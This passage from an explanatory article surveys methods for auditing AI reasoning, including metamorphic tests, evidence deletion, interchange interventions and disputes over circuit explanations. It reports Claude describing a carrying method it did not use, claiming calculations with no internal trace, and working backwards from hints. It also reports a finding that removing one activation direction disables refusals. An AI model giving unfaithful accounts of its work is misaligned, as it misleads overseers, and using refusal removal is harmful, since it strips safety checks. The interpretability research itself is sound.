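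The relation must hold whenever the program is correct. A violation therefore reveals a fault, even if the tester can't tell which output is wrong, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*. But a faulty program may also satisfy the relation. Chen, Cheung and Yiu's report, now online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), adds that testers generally need knowledge of the subject to find good relations.

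Doubling a fraction's numerator and denominator doesn't change its reduced form, so an auditor could check whether a model reduces 16/64 and 32/128 to the same fraction. A model that strikes out shared digits gets 1/4 for 16/64, but for 32/128 it strikes out the 2s and gets 3/18, or 1/6. The answers disagree, so the method must have failed on at least one of the fractions. The auditor can conclude this without seeing the trace or knowing that 1/4 is correct, but can't tell from the disagreement alone which answer is wrong or which step caused the error.

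Relations between questions in ordinary language are harder to get right. Terragni's group collected 191 of them from earlier research on language software, implemented 36, and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. The models violated the relations in 18 per cent of tests on average. Of the 937 violations the researchers examined by hand, only about 62 per cent were real faults. A violation may not be a fault if, for example, a paraphrase slightly changes the meaning of a question, so that a different answer is appropriate.

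### Rewriting questions by the rules of logic

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, try to avoid such accidents by changing a question's logical form before its wording. Each question has some premises and a conclusion, and the model must say whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown given the premises. A program rewrites the question in first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", using a rule that can't affect the answer. A language model then translates the new version into English. *LGMT* uses 20 such rules in four groups.

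| What changes | Number of relations | Example | Average share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula | 10 | "If A, then B" becomes "not A, or B" | 24.8% |
| The names | 2 | "TikTok is a social media application" becomes "a has property P" | 33.1% |
| The set of premises | 5 | The premises appear in another order | 16.3% |
| The conclusion | 3 | "Or five times five equals one" follows the conclusion | 33.8% |

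Zhou and colleagues generated 76,298 pairs of questions from three logic benchmarks and tested six models on a sample of 3,091. The share of pairs answered inconsistently ranged from 20.8 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.4 per cent for DeepSeek Reasoner. In one case, a model correctly accepted a conclusion about a text summarisation program but changed its answer to "unknown" when abstract symbols replaced the meaningful terms. Zhou and colleagues infer that the models rely on familiar words as well as logical structure.

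They also checked whether the violations were real. GPT-5.4 screened 360 of them for changes of meaning and flagged 54, which people examined. They found five false alarms (1.4 per cent), four from changes of meaning and one from an error in reading a model's output. This is far lower than the rate for ordinary paraphrases, but people examined only the flagged cases for changes of meaning, so the true rate is higher if GPT-5.4 missed any.

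Because the benchmarks come with correct answers, Zhou and colleagues could also measure how many errors the method misses. GPT-5.2 answered both questions correctly in 56.8 per cent of pairs, gave inconsistent answers in 26.8 per cent, and gave the same wrong answer twice in 16.4 per cent. When its answers were consistent, they were right about 78 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on the original questions was 73 per cent, so passing the consistency check made a right answer only slightly more likely.

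A lower rate of violations doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. When DeepSeek Reasoner was instructed to reason step by step, its violations rose from 20.7 to 29.4 per cent of pairs, but its accuracy on the original questions also rose, from 61.8 to 72.4 per cent. The share of pairs in which it gave the same wrong answer twice fell from 29.4 to 13.9 per cent, so its violation rate had been lower before partly because it repeated wrong answers more often. An auditor without the correct answers would have seen only the rise in violations and might have concluded that the instruction did harm.

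### Taking the evidence away

An auditor can also remove a piece of evidence and ask the same question again. If the answer doesn't change, the model didn't need that evidence to reach it, even if the trace cites it as a reason.

*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this test on questions that require a model to combine several facts. Suppose a text states that Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript called *Winter Letters*, and elsewhere that *Winter Letters* is on display at the Harbor Museum. The question is which museum displays the manuscript by Evan's son. It is meant to require both facts, but if the text mentions only one museum, the model can guess the answer from the second fact alone.

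Tao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of necessity. Evidence is conceptually necessary if the remaining text offers no sufficient path to the answer without it. It is behaviourally necessary for a particular model if that model answers correctly with the evidence and incorrectly without it. Evidence can be necessary to the argument but not to a model, because the model may remember the answer from training or find a shortcut that the question's author overlooked.

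They measure behavioural necessity over the questions that the model answers correctly with the full text. If there are N such questions, question i has Hᵢ pieces of evidence, and dᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers correctly without piece h and 0 if it doesn't, then

behavioural necessity rate = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Hᵢ) Σₕ (1 − dᵢₕ).

If the model needs only one of a question's three pieces of evidence, that question contributes 1/3. A control deletes background text of similar length to make sure that losing the evidence is what matters.

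Three recent models from DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba took the test on five existing benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Behavioural necessity rate | Accuracy with the full text | Accuracy without background text | Accuracy without one piece of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
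| FalseCoTQA | 43.5% | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

Even in the last two benchmarks, whose designers had added false leads to make shortcuts harder, correct answers stayed correct after more than half of the deletions. The model therefore often reached a correct answer without combining all the facts.

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions. They replaced real people and places with invented ones so the models couldn't rely on memory. For each step, they also added a complete path to a wrong answer. In the museum example, Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at the West Museum. The model now has to use the fact about the son to choose between the museums. The average behavioural necessity rate rose from 27.4 to 94.4 per cent, while accuracy with the full text remained between 68.5 and 83.5 per cent. Between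 64 and 70 per cent of the wrong answers exactly matched one of the planned wrong answers.

The same three models scored very differently on the original and rebuilt questions, so the rate reflects the questions at least as much as the models. A low rate isn't always a fault in the model. If someone deletes the statement that Paris is the capital of France, a well-informed model should still be able to use that fact. The model may also have used the evidence when it was there and reached the same answer another way when it wasn't, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove the original trace was unfaithful. A high rate shows that the answer depends on the evidence, but not that the model draws a valid conclusion from it.

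The published test needs correct answers and a list of the evidence for each step, so it is not reference-free. An auditor without these could delete the facts that a trace cites and see if the model's answer changes, regardless of whether the answer is correct. This would test the trace's account of what the model relied on, but only through the model's inputs and outputs. To see how the network uses a fact, researchers have to intervene on its activations.

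### How a consistent error passes

The fraction 16/65 shows how a wrong method can pass all of these checks. A model that strikes out the sixes gets 1/5, which is incorrect. If the auditor again doubles both numbers, the model strikes out the shared 3 in 32/130 and gets 2/10, which also equals 1/5. Multiplying by four gives 64/260, which the model reduces to 4/20, and multiplying by six gives 96/390, which it reduces to 6/30. Both equal 1/5, so the model appears consistent. Striking out the shared digit doesn't give a different value until eight times the original, where 128/520 becomes 18/50.

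Removing evidence doesn't expose the error either. The model can't answer without the denominator, so the test shows that it uses the denominator but not that it uses it wrongly. A search for support would catch the deletion if the model that labels the relations marks deleting digits as invalid. If that model makes the same mistake, it will label each line of the trace as following from the one before. As with majority answers, using a different model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

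Someone also has to choose which relations to check, and that choice can determine whether the audit finds an error. An auditor who multiplied 16/65 by eight would catch an error that one who doubled it would miss. The rules of arithmetic at least determine which relations must hold. In medicine, a recommendation shouldn't change if only the patient's name does, but whether it should change if the patient is five years older depends on the condition, and the auditor would need a doctor to judge that.

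Deciding what counts as support involves a similar choice. In the urology case, the physicians accepted the statement that the absence of fever, blood in the urine and sudden severe pain made an emergency unlikely. The program marked this statement as an orphan because it found no support for it earlier in the text. Doctors fill that gap with general medical knowledge. Kohli and colleagues could add this knowledge to the case notes as premises, but they would first have to decide which medical claims to treat as true.

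## Testing a proposed internal mechanism

Researchers change a network's activations while it works on a question and see how the answer changes. They do this to find out what the network does with a fact, not only whether its answer depends on that fact. The auditor still needs a standard, in this case a proposed mechanism, which is an algorithm that the network may be carrying out.

### Swapping activations between two questions

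The main test is the interchange intervention, which has four steps:

1. The auditor proposes an algorithm and names its intermediate variables.
2. The auditor picks the part of the network that seems to hold one of these variables.
3. A program runs the network on two questions, a base and a source, and copies that part's activations from the source run into the base run.
4. The auditor makes the same swap in the algorithm and checks whether the network now gives the same output.

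Suppose a network reduces fractions, and the auditor suspects that it finds the greatest common divisor and then divides the numerator and denominator by it. The base question is 16/64, whose greatest common divisor is 16, and the source question is 24/40, whose divisor is 8. If the chosen part holds the divisor, the swap should make the network divide 16 and 64 by 8 and answer 2/8. If the network still answers 1/4, either that part doesn't hold the divisor or the network doesn't use it. If the network answers 3/5, the part probably holds the whole answer to the source question.

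The answer 2/8 would be wrong under an answer key because it isn't in lowest terms, but it counts as a success here because the algorithm predicts it. Unlike a reference path, a proposed mechanism doesn't have to be correct as long as it describes what the network does. An auditor could use the same test to check whether a network strikes out shared digits. If the network passed, the auditor would have good evidence that its method is invalid.

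The auditor repeats the swap for K pairs of questions and calculates

interchange intervention accuracy = (1/K) Σₖ 1[N(bₖ ← sₖ) = A(bₖ ← sₖ)],

where N(bₖ ← sₖ) is the network's output on base question k after the swap from source question k, and A(bₖ ← sₖ) is the algorithm's. If the two agree for 180 of 200 pairs, the accuracy is 0.9. When the network responds to every such swap as the algorithm does, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

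The score depends on the choice of pairs. If both fractions in a pair have the same greatest common divisor, the algorithm predicts no change, so even an irrelevant part of the network passes. If 120 of the 200 pairs were like this, an irrelevant part would score 0.6. Some swaps also fail to distinguish dividing once by the greatest common divisor from halving repeatedly. A network that counts halvings would halve 24/40 three times, and halving 16/64 three times gives 2/8, the same result as dividing by 8. To test for halvings, the auditor would have to look for an intermediate fraction such as 8/32, which dividing once by 8 does not produce.

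*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this test and several related ones. One of them, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with those from inputs that the proposal treats as equivalent, and checks whether the output stays the same. For example, the greatest common divisor is 16 for both 32/48 and 16/64, so copying the activations for that divisor from the first run into the second should still give 1/4.

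Swaps also work in large language models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude answered Austin, but when the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. At least for this question, then, Claude was using the state as an intermediate step rather than simply recalling a memorised answer.

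A swap may also change the model's preferences without changing its answer. Barez and colleagues give a measure for this:

recovery = (M_swapped − M_base) / (M_source − M_base),

where M is a score such as the model's preference for Sacramento over Austin. Suppose M is −4 for the Texas question, 6 for a similar question about California, and 4 for the Texas question after the swap. The recovery is then 8/10, or 0.8. The measure is hard to interpret when the base and source scores are close together, and it can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

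Researchers also remove a circuit to test whether it is necessary, and disable everything else to test whether it is sufficient. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Networks often have several routes to the same result, so removing one may have little effect even if the network normally uses it.

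### Where the proposal comes from

An interchange intervention requires a proposed path, because the path determines which variable to swap and what output to expect. The objection that an audit presupposes a path is right in this sense, but the auditor doesn't need to know that the path is correct, or even that the network follows it. The auditor can come up with a path to test by exploring the network.

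Some exploratory methods don't require a proposed algorithm. In activation patching, researchers replace the activations of one part of the model and measure how much the output changes, without predicting the new output. An automated method called ACDC does this for each connection in turn and discards those with little effect. These methods can show which parts matter for a behaviour, but researchers still have to propose and test an explanation of what those parts compute.

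Exploration can also correct a mistaken proposal. Anthropic's researchers expected Claude to write rhyming verse word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. They found instead that possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before Claude began the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit".

### A dispute about shuffled cards

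Researchers have disagreed about mechanisms even in networks small enough to examine completely. The best-known dispute concerns networks that combine the elements of a group. A group is, roughly, a collection of operations in which any two combine to make another, each can be undone, and one changes nothing.

Shuffles of a fixed number of cards form a group. Suppose four cards are in the order 1 2 3 4. One shuffle exchanges the first and third cards, giving 3 2 1 4, and a second reverses the whole row, giving 4 1 2 3. A single shuffle could have produced the same final order, and the network's task is to identify that shuffle from the other two. Five cards have 120 possible shuffles, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to ask about, and a program can compute every answer.

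The networks in the dispute have one hidden layer. Each neuron in it adds a number that depends on one shuffle to a number that depends on the other. The neuron outputs this sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. These outputs raise or lower the score of each possible answer.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs, then multiplies the result by the matrix that would undo a candidate answer. If the candidate is right, the final product is the matrix for the shuffle that changes nothing. The network can detect this matrix by its trace, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. For one common choice of matrices, the trace is one less than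 the number of cards the shuffle leaves in place, so it is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the networks rely on subgroups, smaller groups within the group, such as all the shuffles that leave the first card where it is. A coset is the set produced by combining one shuffle with each member of a subgroup, either always before it or always after it. For example, all the shuffles that move the first card to the fifth place form one coset.

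In Stander and colleagues' account, a neuron may test whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some middle place, and the second fills place 5 with the card from some middle place. The card reaches place 5 only if the two middle places are the same. In their example, the neuron in effect gives the five places the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, then adds the value of one shuffle's middle place and subtracts the value of the other's. The result is 0 if the places match.

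If the first shuffle moves the card to place 2 and the second takes its card from place 4, the sum is −2 − 2 = −4. The neuron can't output a negative number, so it outputs 0 here too, although the card has not reached place 5. A second neuron with the signs reversed outputs 4, which distinguishes the two cases. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

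Stander and colleagues got this idea by noticing that the values of one neuron in a network fell into a few tight clusters, which turned out to be the cosets of a subgroup. Because the five-card group has only 156 subgroups, they could search all of them for the best match to each neuron. They trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six. More than 99.2 per cent of the neurons met their criterion for concentrating on cosets, and most of these had almost constant values within each coset. Removing the neurons that did not meet the criterion left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks.

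Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. Chughtai's group had pointed out that the networks' scores for candidate answers correlate with the traces of the matrices. Stander and colleagues proved that a network that counts shared cosets would show the same correlation, so the correlation doesn't favour either account.

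### Predictions that a rival mechanism also passes

Stander and colleagues also tested their account by altering the networks in ways that should either preserve or destroy the cancellation between the two numbers. For example, reversing the sign of both numbers should not affect the answers, but reversing only one should make them wrong. The results matched their predictions.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these experiments on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only 0, so the coset account can't apply.

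| Change to the network | Accuracy, shuffles of five cards | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the stored values for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both numbers | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one number | 0% | 0% |
| Let neurons output the size of a negative sum instead of 0 | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
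| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had an effect in the same direction in both kinds of network. The experiments could have refuted the coset account but didn't. However, they give it little support over rival accounts that make the same predictions. None of the experiments swaps a single variable between two questions, which would have required a more specific prediction, such as which wrong answer the network should give if the card's middle place came from another shuffle.

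Wu and colleagues then proposed a third account that combines the first two. If the corners of a tetrahedron are numbered 1 to 4, every shuffle of four cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way. Matrices can describe these rotations and reflections, as in Chughtai's account, and the shuffles that send one corner to a particular place form a coset, as in Stander and colleagues' account. For five cards, the figure has five corners and needs four dimensions.

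In this account, the network measures how far each corner lies along one fixed direction after a shuffle has moved it. Each neuron compares two corners, one moved by each input, so a complete set covers 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. This explains why networks in the 2023 results had learned one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The smallest figure for the family learned less often has ten corners, so a complete set would need 100 neurons.

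### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

To test their account, Wu and colleagues used it to prove how accurate each network must be. Their program, called a verifier, works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above the best wrong one.
3. It calculates a limit on how much the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that margin.
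4. It counts the questions for which the margin is larger than that limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

Suppose the idealised network gives the right answer a lead of 10 points. If the differences can reduce this lead by at most 6, the right answer still leads by at least 4 in the real network. If they could reduce it by as much as 12, the verifier can't guarantee the answer and doesn't count the question, even if the real network gets it right.

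The explanation also implies that a candidate answer's score depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, not on which two shuffles the network received. The idealised margin is therefore the same for all 14,400 questions, so the verifier can find it by running a single question.

The guarantee can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the explanation. A bad explanation typically produces an idealised network with too small a margin or too little resemblance to the real one, which lowers the guarantee. The verifier therefore needs no reference mechanism, but it still needs the right answers, which the rule for combining shuffles supplies.

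Wu and colleagues judge an explanation of a network by both the accuracy it guarantees and the time it saves compared with running every question. They consider time because running every question establishes the network's exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network. On 100 networks trained on five cards, running every question took 2.20 seconds on average, while their verifier took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 per cent.

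That average combines two very different groups. The verifier guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. Among the failures, Wu and colleagues found 45 networks that didn't fit their explanation. Some used different directions for different pairs of corners, and some lacked certain pairs. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers reported, so checking only for those properties would not have revealed that nearly half worked differently.

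A verifier based on cosets guaranteed 0 per cent for every network. This doesn't refute the coset account, which barely specifies the exact values a neuron should use when the card misses its target, so the verifier had to assume worst-case values. Wu and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary, and that the coset account describes something real. They regard a high guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation and a low one as weak evidence against it. Their experiments with addition modulo 53 suggest that interventions, by contrast, can refute an explanation more easily than confirm it. Even a high guarantee doesn't rule out a different explanation that would support an equally high guarantee.

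### What a guarantee costs in a larger network

The time needed to run every question grows with the cube of the number of shuffles, because the network must score every possible answer to every pair, while the time for Wu and colleagues' verifier grows with the square. Going from five cards to six raises the number of shuffles from 120 to 720. If the number of neurons stays the same, running every question then takes 216 times as long, and the verifier takes 36 times as long. With ten cards there would be about 13 trillion pairs. A quicker version of the calculation avoids going through the pairs, but it gives a looser guarantee.

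A guarantee would be much harder to get for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, too many to run, so the guarantee would have to come from an explanation. But the verifier treats whatever the explanation leaves out as possible error. If a circuit explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, the rest could easily outweigh the margin. Small uncertainties in one layer can also grow as they pass through later layers. And most prompts, unlike shuffles, have no rule that gives the right answer, so it is unclear what the guarantee would state.

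### How Claude adds 36 and 59

For larger models, researchers rely on partial explanations, which can still reveal a mechanism that nobody would have thought to test. Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older models, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found that one route roughly estimates the sum while a parallel route works out its last digit exactly. The model combines the two results to get 95.

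If the rough route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the other route gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95. Neither route has to carry a 1 from the units to the tens. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1. They suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own internal way of doing the sum.

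Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 would pass most of the checks an auditor could apply to a text. Claude says it added 6 and 9 to get 15, wrote the 5 and carried the 1, then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Every step is valid and the answer, 95, is right, yet the explanation is unfaithful. Wrong answers might not reveal the mechanism either, because someone who forgot to carry would answer 85, and so would a network whose rough estimate was ten too low.

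An auditor who expected carrying could test for it with an interchange intervention. The sum 36 + 59 carries a 1 and 31 + 52 carries nothing, so copying the carry from the second sum into the first should give 85. If no part of the network passed this test, the auditor might conclude that the network doesn't carry, or only that the carry is somewhere else. Either way, the auditor wouldn't learn about the rough estimate, because the schoolbook method has no such variable.

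The auditor might also mistake the last-digit route for confirmation that Claude uses schoolbook addition, which works out the last digit too. One part of that route is active when Claude adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It is also active when Claude predicts the year in a journal citation, apparently by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Schoolbook addition would produce the same change, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. An auditor who tested only the last digit would have seen the expected result and might have stopped testing.

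The finding applies to sums that Claude does without writing anything down. Claude explained its method afterwards, when asked. If it had written out the carrying before answering, it might have used those steps to reach the answer, in which case the explanation would have been faithful.

Anthropic also examined steps that Claude wrote before answering. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found signs inside the model of the intermediate step Claude described, computing the square root of 64. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

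A failure to find a calculation is weaker evidence than a successful swap, because the method captures only a fraction of what the network computes. It analyzes a simplified replacement for the network, with components that are easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that this replacement only approximates some of the original computation. The method also takes as given which earlier words the network attends to at each point, so it can't explain why. A person needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of even a few dozen words, and the traces auditors most want to check can run to thousands of words.

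## When several internal mechanisms fit the evidence

Experiments meant to support one explanation of the card-shuffling networks gave the same results in networks that explanation couldn't describe. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how often rival explanations of one network pass the same tests in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They use the statistical term "identifiability" to mean that the evidence singles out one explanation. An explanation, as they define it, states which algorithm the network carries out and where in the network. The evidence therefore identifies the mechanism only if a single combination of algorithm and location passes the tests.

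### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a program could examine all its circuits.

The program ran two searches. The first began with the location, deleting neurons and connections in every combination and keeping each circuit that still computed XOR perfectly by itself. It then tried to interpret every neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept the interpretations that matched the neuron's activations. The second search began with an algorithm, a formula for XOR, and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. It kept only the locations with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.

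| What varies | What stays fixed | How many passed |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | The behaviour | 85 |
| The reading of a circuit | The circuit | 536 per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | The behaviour | Both of the two tried |
| The location of the algorithm | The algorithm | 159 for the two algorithms together |

Altogether, 45,543 readings of circuits and 159 placements of algorithms passed.

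Another network of the same size shows how two readings of a circuit can both fit. One of its circuits has 24 readings, two of which assign the same gate to every neuron except the last. In one, the output neuron reverses its first input, regardless of the second. In the other, it is on only when the first input is off and the second is on. The two gates give different results only when both inputs are off, which never happens in this network. An auditor could force both inputs off to test which gate fits, but the result would describe the network's behavior in a state it never enters.

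The totals exaggerate the disagreement, because some of the explanations hardly differ and the program counts a circuit with one dispensable connection separately from the same circuit without it. But the four kinds of multiplicity are real, and they increased with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. The figures for the first search are lower bounds, because the program tested only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

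Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why it would.

### Different circuits in pretrained models

Much of the work on larger models uses a task in which the model completes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. Given "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

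Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched OpenAI's GPT-2 for a circuit that does this task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each got every example right with the rest of the network switched off. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the two circuits' combined total. The researchers conclude that a circuit is one of many possible ways to do a task and shouldn't be presented as the mechanism.

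Chen and colleagues' own results suggest that the small overlap matters. When they removed either circuit, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, although more than nine-tenths of the other circuit remained. Only 11 connections appeared in the circuits from all 20 searches, but with those 11 alone the model got over 90 per cent of the examples right, and with just three of them it got 86.7 per cent. However, when they split the task by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each half that used none of those three connections. So whether the model has a common core for the task depends partly on what counts as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well while combining several mechanisms, each for different examples.

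Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different circuits can be samples of the same computation. In their main task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models in the Pythia family of open language models, using tokens that were rare or common in the training data. The circuits differed, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. Swapping activations between rare and common tokens also worked.

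The choice of unit also affects how consistent and task-specific a circuit is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent, but disabling one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as disabling the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons were task-specific but inconsistent.

### Two analysts with different settings

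The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts studying the same model with the same software would file compatible accounts.

The study, published in August, varied seven choices, including how to search for a circuit, how to disable a component, how to score the result and how large a circuit to accept. All the options came from published software. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations on GPT-2 small and the task with the names. A program turned each accepted circuit into a short statement, for instance that the behaviour depends mostly on the early layers and involves many components. The acceptance rule rejected every circuit in about half the combinations, which left 7,561 statements.

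Mahale measures disagreement by the probability that two analyses chosen at random give different statements,

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of analyses, n is the number that gave a particular statement, and the sum covers all the statements. If six of ten analyses gave one statement and four gave another, F would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 0.53.

For the real analyses, F was 0.732. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the early layers (41.1 per cent of analyses), and the next most common attributed it to the late layers (28.5 per cent). Requiring everyone to use the same scoring metric reduced F only to 0.594. Leaving circuit size out of the statement and comparing only circuits of equal size reduced it to 0.271.

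The 0.732 figure probably overstates the disagreement among explanations that work. A third of the statements came from circuits with only ten connections, and the smallest circuits got about 51 per cent of the examples right, when guessing between two names would get 50. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections produced the same statement, but so did random sets of connections of that size, because sets that large touch every part of the network. At sizes in between, two circuits of equal size disagreed between 34 and 58 per cent of the time, which is still too often for an auditor to rely on one analysis.

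Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable, as Makou and colleagues found in their models. Even when two circuits were both accurate, they rarely agreed more than chance would predict on which examples they got right. The two studies may not conflict, since Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the search method fixed, while Mahale changed the method. Mahale has so far studied only one model and one task.

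### Every subset of twelve neurons

When changing the activations of a group of neurons changes a model's answer, the whole group may not be needed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined how much of the group is needed.

One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but reaching it requires first identifying the main character as Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. The model then favored Simba as the answer. Across small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the same procedure worked for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. Changing 12 random neurons never worked.

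Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in the Qwen model, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. Yavuz measured confidence as the right answer's score minus that of the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where this difference was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at some of the data, and the cases also differed in their questions.

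Simple arithmetic could explain much of the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 0.5. Overturning a lead of 2 takes five neurons, and the group contains two separate sets of five. Overturning a lead of 4 takes nine, and any two sets of nine must overlap. A model with a small lead may therefore have no more mechanisms than one with a large lead. Its answer is easier to change, so finding a subset that changes it is weaker evidence that the subset is the mechanism.

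### What an auditor can certify anyway

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure how often interchange interventions on a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, change the answer as expected. By this measure, an auditor could certify that some set of at most three heads succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time by finding one such set, but would have to rule out every single head and every pair to certify that no smaller set succeeds that often.

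In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set was sufficient. Each certificate took between 32 and about 45,000 swaps, with at most a 5 per cent chance of certifying a false claim. Ruling out every pair of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 swaps. They also certified that removing one direction from a model's activations largely stops it from refusing harmful requests. In five models, refusal rates fell from 65–91 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent.

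These claims of sufficiency can all be true even if a second set of heads also works. But they don't show whether the network's method is valid. An auditor who found that swapping three heads changed 1/4 to 1/5 would know where to intervene, but not whether the network divides fractions or deletes digits.

Another proposal is to require an explanation to pass several independent tests, and Yavuz's first experiment shows why this helps. A small Qwen model had to choose between two capital cities. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, whereas changing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons also mattered for new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because they had nearly the same values whichever country the question was about. The neurons had passed the usual checks, but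 there was no sign that they carried information about the country.

More tests let an auditor reject more explanations, but they don't guarantee that only one will remain. Chen and colleagues' two circuits both passed three tests: each was accurate, each was sparse, and the network did badly without it. Choosing the simplest remaining explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

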